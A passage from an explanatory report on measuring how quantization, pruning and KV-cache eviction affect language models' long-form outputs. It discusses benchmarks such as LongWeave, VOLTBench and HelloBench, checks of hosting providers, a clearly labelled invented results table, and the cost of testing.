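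It is less clear why the longer outputs suffered. The problems don't depend on each other, and Moment-KV and SCOPE kept all the problems in the cache. The model may have lost its place in the list after the software deleted its earlier answers. If so, many of the lost points would come from skipped or misnumbered answers, not bad arithmetic. Counting missing answers separately would help show whether this happened.

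The results probably overstate how well Moment-KV would work in practice, because Jana and colleagues chose α separately for each benchmark and cache size, with values from 0.20 to 0.98, and a user wouldn't know the best value in advance. With a 1,024-token cache, SCOPE scored 44.2% on the longer GSM8K outputs and Moment-KV scored 40.3%. Eviction also slowed generation in their speed test, from 34.3 tokens per second with a full cache to 20.7 with Moment-KV. Both models they tested were non-reasoning models, so the experiment should be repeated on reasoning models.

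### Stories, reports and other documents

A long document has no final answer to check, so testers have to decide what makes it good. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds each writing task around facts or rules that software can check. The benchmark has seven tasks with target lengths of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. In one, the software adds style errors to a working Python program, and the model has to correct them without breaking the program. In another, the model writes a biography that must include every fact on a list. Most tasks have several sub-scores, which the benchmark combines with a harmonic mean. Sub-scores of 90% and 10% give 18%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%, so a model can't make up for a broken program with tidy style.

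One LongWeave task would be especially useful for testing compressed models. The model follows the rules of a simple three-state machine and writes down the state after each step. Every step is equally easy, but each depends on the one before, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Lists of separate GSM8K problems don't test for errors that carry forward in this way. The tester would have to choose a length that the original model can handle, because two of the weaker models in LongWeave scored below 4% on the task.

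Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on LongWeave, but they often failed to finish reasoning and start the document. Since even uncompressed models do this, only comparing a compressed model with its original can show whether compression makes the problem worse.

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOLTBench, a benchmark with prompts for stories, program libraries and other documents with 5 to 500 sections. Software runs the programs to check them, and a model judges the stories. The benchmark also runs each prompt five times and measures how much the length and the number of sections vary. Comparing this variation before and after compression would show whether a model has become less reliable, even if its average output is the same.

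Consistent output length can be misleading, however. An ordinary model asked to write 16,000 tokens stopped at around 900 words nearly every time. Its lengths varied little because it kept failing in the same way, so the tester also has to compare each length with the target.

VOLTBench also shows that a model judge can give high scores to outputs that are far too short. In a task that called for a 100-section story of about 20,000 words, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,198 words and got the highest quality score, 93.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176 words and scored 88.7%. The judge seems to have scored the text it was given without penalizing what was missing. Checking length and the number of sections first would prevent this, but a judge may still miss contradictions between distant parts of a document.

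Simpler automatic scores are less reliable. *HelloBench* (2024), a benchmark of open-ended writing tasks, compared several scoring methods with human ratings. A checklist applied by a model matched those ratings most closely. Older measures that count words shared with a reference text matched them poorly, and some gave better scores to texts that people rated lower.

In one of the few tests of compressed models on these benchmarks, Jana and colleagues scored HelloBench outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They compared the outputs with reference texts from another model. At 2,000 tokens, Moment-KV scored 0.201 and the full cache scored 0.184. The higher score shows only that Moment-KV's wording was slightly closer to the other model's, so it is almost no evidence of whether eviction harmed the writing.

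*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* tested five quantized models on writing biographies and stories, though these were only about 250 to 650 tokens long. With 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, the stories followed as many instructions as before. But coherence fell in four of the five models, by an average of 10% in Llama-3.1-8B (leaving out one 8-bit format) and 6.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. A test that only counted the instructions followed would have missed this drop. This is better evidence than the LongWeave and VOLTBench papers provide, because they do not compare compressed models with their originals.

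In the biographies, 4-bit formats lowered the factuality score by 1.3 to 2.1 points on average. Most of that drop came from responses with no checkable facts, which score zero. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of such responses rose from 29% to 52% in one 4-bit format. The lower score therefore doesn't mean the models made more false statements. We still have very little evidence about how compression affects documents of several thousand words.

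### What users receive from a hosting company

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which may compress the models further or change their settings. The developers' published scores may therefore not apply to the versions people use.

Moonshot's newer tool for checking hosts adds a long-output test to catch cache bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks hide. Its earlier tool focused on tool calls and later covered K2 Thinking, according to Kimi, the website for Moonshot's models. After K2 Thinking's release, users reported odd benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot also found large differences between its own service and other hosts on a public benchmark.

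The check begins by sending the host requests with forbidden values for temperature, repetition penalties and other settings, as EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains. The host passes if it rejects these values and accepts the defaults. This makes testers less likely to mistake the effects of a wrong temperature for damage from compression.

The long-output test runs all 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times each, with up to 98,304 tokens per output. K2.6 scores 98.4% on Moonshot's own service. A badly damaged copy could score much lower, but mild damage might not show because the problems are so easy for this model. Harder problems would make the test more sensitive. Moonshot reports only accuracy, so publishing token counts and the share of unfinished outputs would add useful information with almost no extra work.

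Some hosts run their own checks. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes comparing prompt formats with the developer's and using KL divergence to assess quantization. Fireworks sells hosting, so this is partly advertising. KL divergence on a fixed text also would not show whether long outputs finish. An outside tester can send the same problems to several hosts and record accuracy, length and why each output stopped. A difference between hosts would show that some customers receive worse outputs, but it would not show whether compression, settings or a software bug is responsible.

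### An invented report

The figures in this example are made up. A developer tests two compressed copies of a reasoning model, A and B, on 400 long problems with a budget of 32,000 tokens.

| Invented results | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice average | 74.0% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| GSM8K, one problem per output | 94.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| KL divergence on the original's traces | | 0.011 | 0.012 |
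| GSM8K, 20 problems per output | 91% | 90% | 76% |
| Long problems: accuracy | 75% | 72% | 60% |
| Accuracy among finished outputs | 78.1% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| Budget exhaustion | 4% | 5% | 22% |
| Loop rate | 1% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Average output (tokens) | 12,000 | 12,600 | 18,000 |
| Tokens per solved problem | 16,000 | 17,500 | 30,000 |
| Accuracy with a budget of 64,000 | 75.5% | 72.8% | 60.5% |

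The first three rows give no reason to prefer either copy. B solves 48 fewer long problems than A, and its accuracy among finished outputs is slightly higher only because it leaves so many problems unfinished. Doubling the token limit lets 16 of B's 88 unfinished outputs finish, but only two of those 16 are correct, so most of the 88 are stuck. B's average output also rises to about 24,000 tokens, a length that the lower limit had hidden.

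The developer then splits the problems into two halves by how long the original model's outputs usually are. On the shorter half, the original solves 180, A 176 and B 170. On the longer half, they solve 120, 112 and 70. B solves 94% as many problems as the original on the shorter half but only 58% as many on the longer half. GSM8K problems are easy, so the result with 20 of them per output suggests that length is part of the cause.

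If both copies generate tokens 1.3 times as fast as the original, A takes about 16% less time per solved problem, while B takes 44% more. A is the better choice, but the developer can't yet claim that it matches the original. Suppose A lost 30 correct answers and gained 18. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.06 one-sided and about 0.11 two-sided, so the loss may or may not be real.

### What a minimal and a full version cost

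A minimal version makes one attempt at each of the 400 long problems and continues unfinished outputs to the larger budget. This takes about 11 million tokens for the original and Model A, and provides all five figures and the split by length. A short test with option scoring adds almost nothing to this total.

A full version might use four attempts at each problem, run all 1,319 GSM8K test problems both singly and in groups of 20, and add LongWeave's 5,600 documents.

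| Part of the full version | Tokens for two models |
|---|---|
| 400 long problems, four attempts each | 43 million |
| GSM8K, singly and in groups of 20 | 6 million |
| LongWeave documents, without reasoning | 42 million |
| Total | 91 million |

This is more than eight times the minimal version, and a reasoning model would also write a trace before each document. Testing several copies made with different calibration samples would increase the total further.

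Testing time depends mostly on model size. Nguyen and colleagues, whose models had at most 14 billion parameters, needed about two hours on one H200 graphics processor to test each pruned model on 387 problems with four attempts each. Moonshot's full check of a much larger model took 15 hours on 16 processors, or 240 processor-hours. Pruning one of Nguyen's models took about an hour, so for a small model, the time needed for a minimal long-output test is comparable to the time needed for compression.

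Of the additions in the full version, GSM8K in groups of 20 provides new information for the fewest tokens, about 3 million for both models at 66 outputs each. One loop can ruin all the later answers in an output, so the 20 answers are not independent. A significance test should therefore treat each output as a single unit, and 66 units are enough to detect only a fairly large loss.
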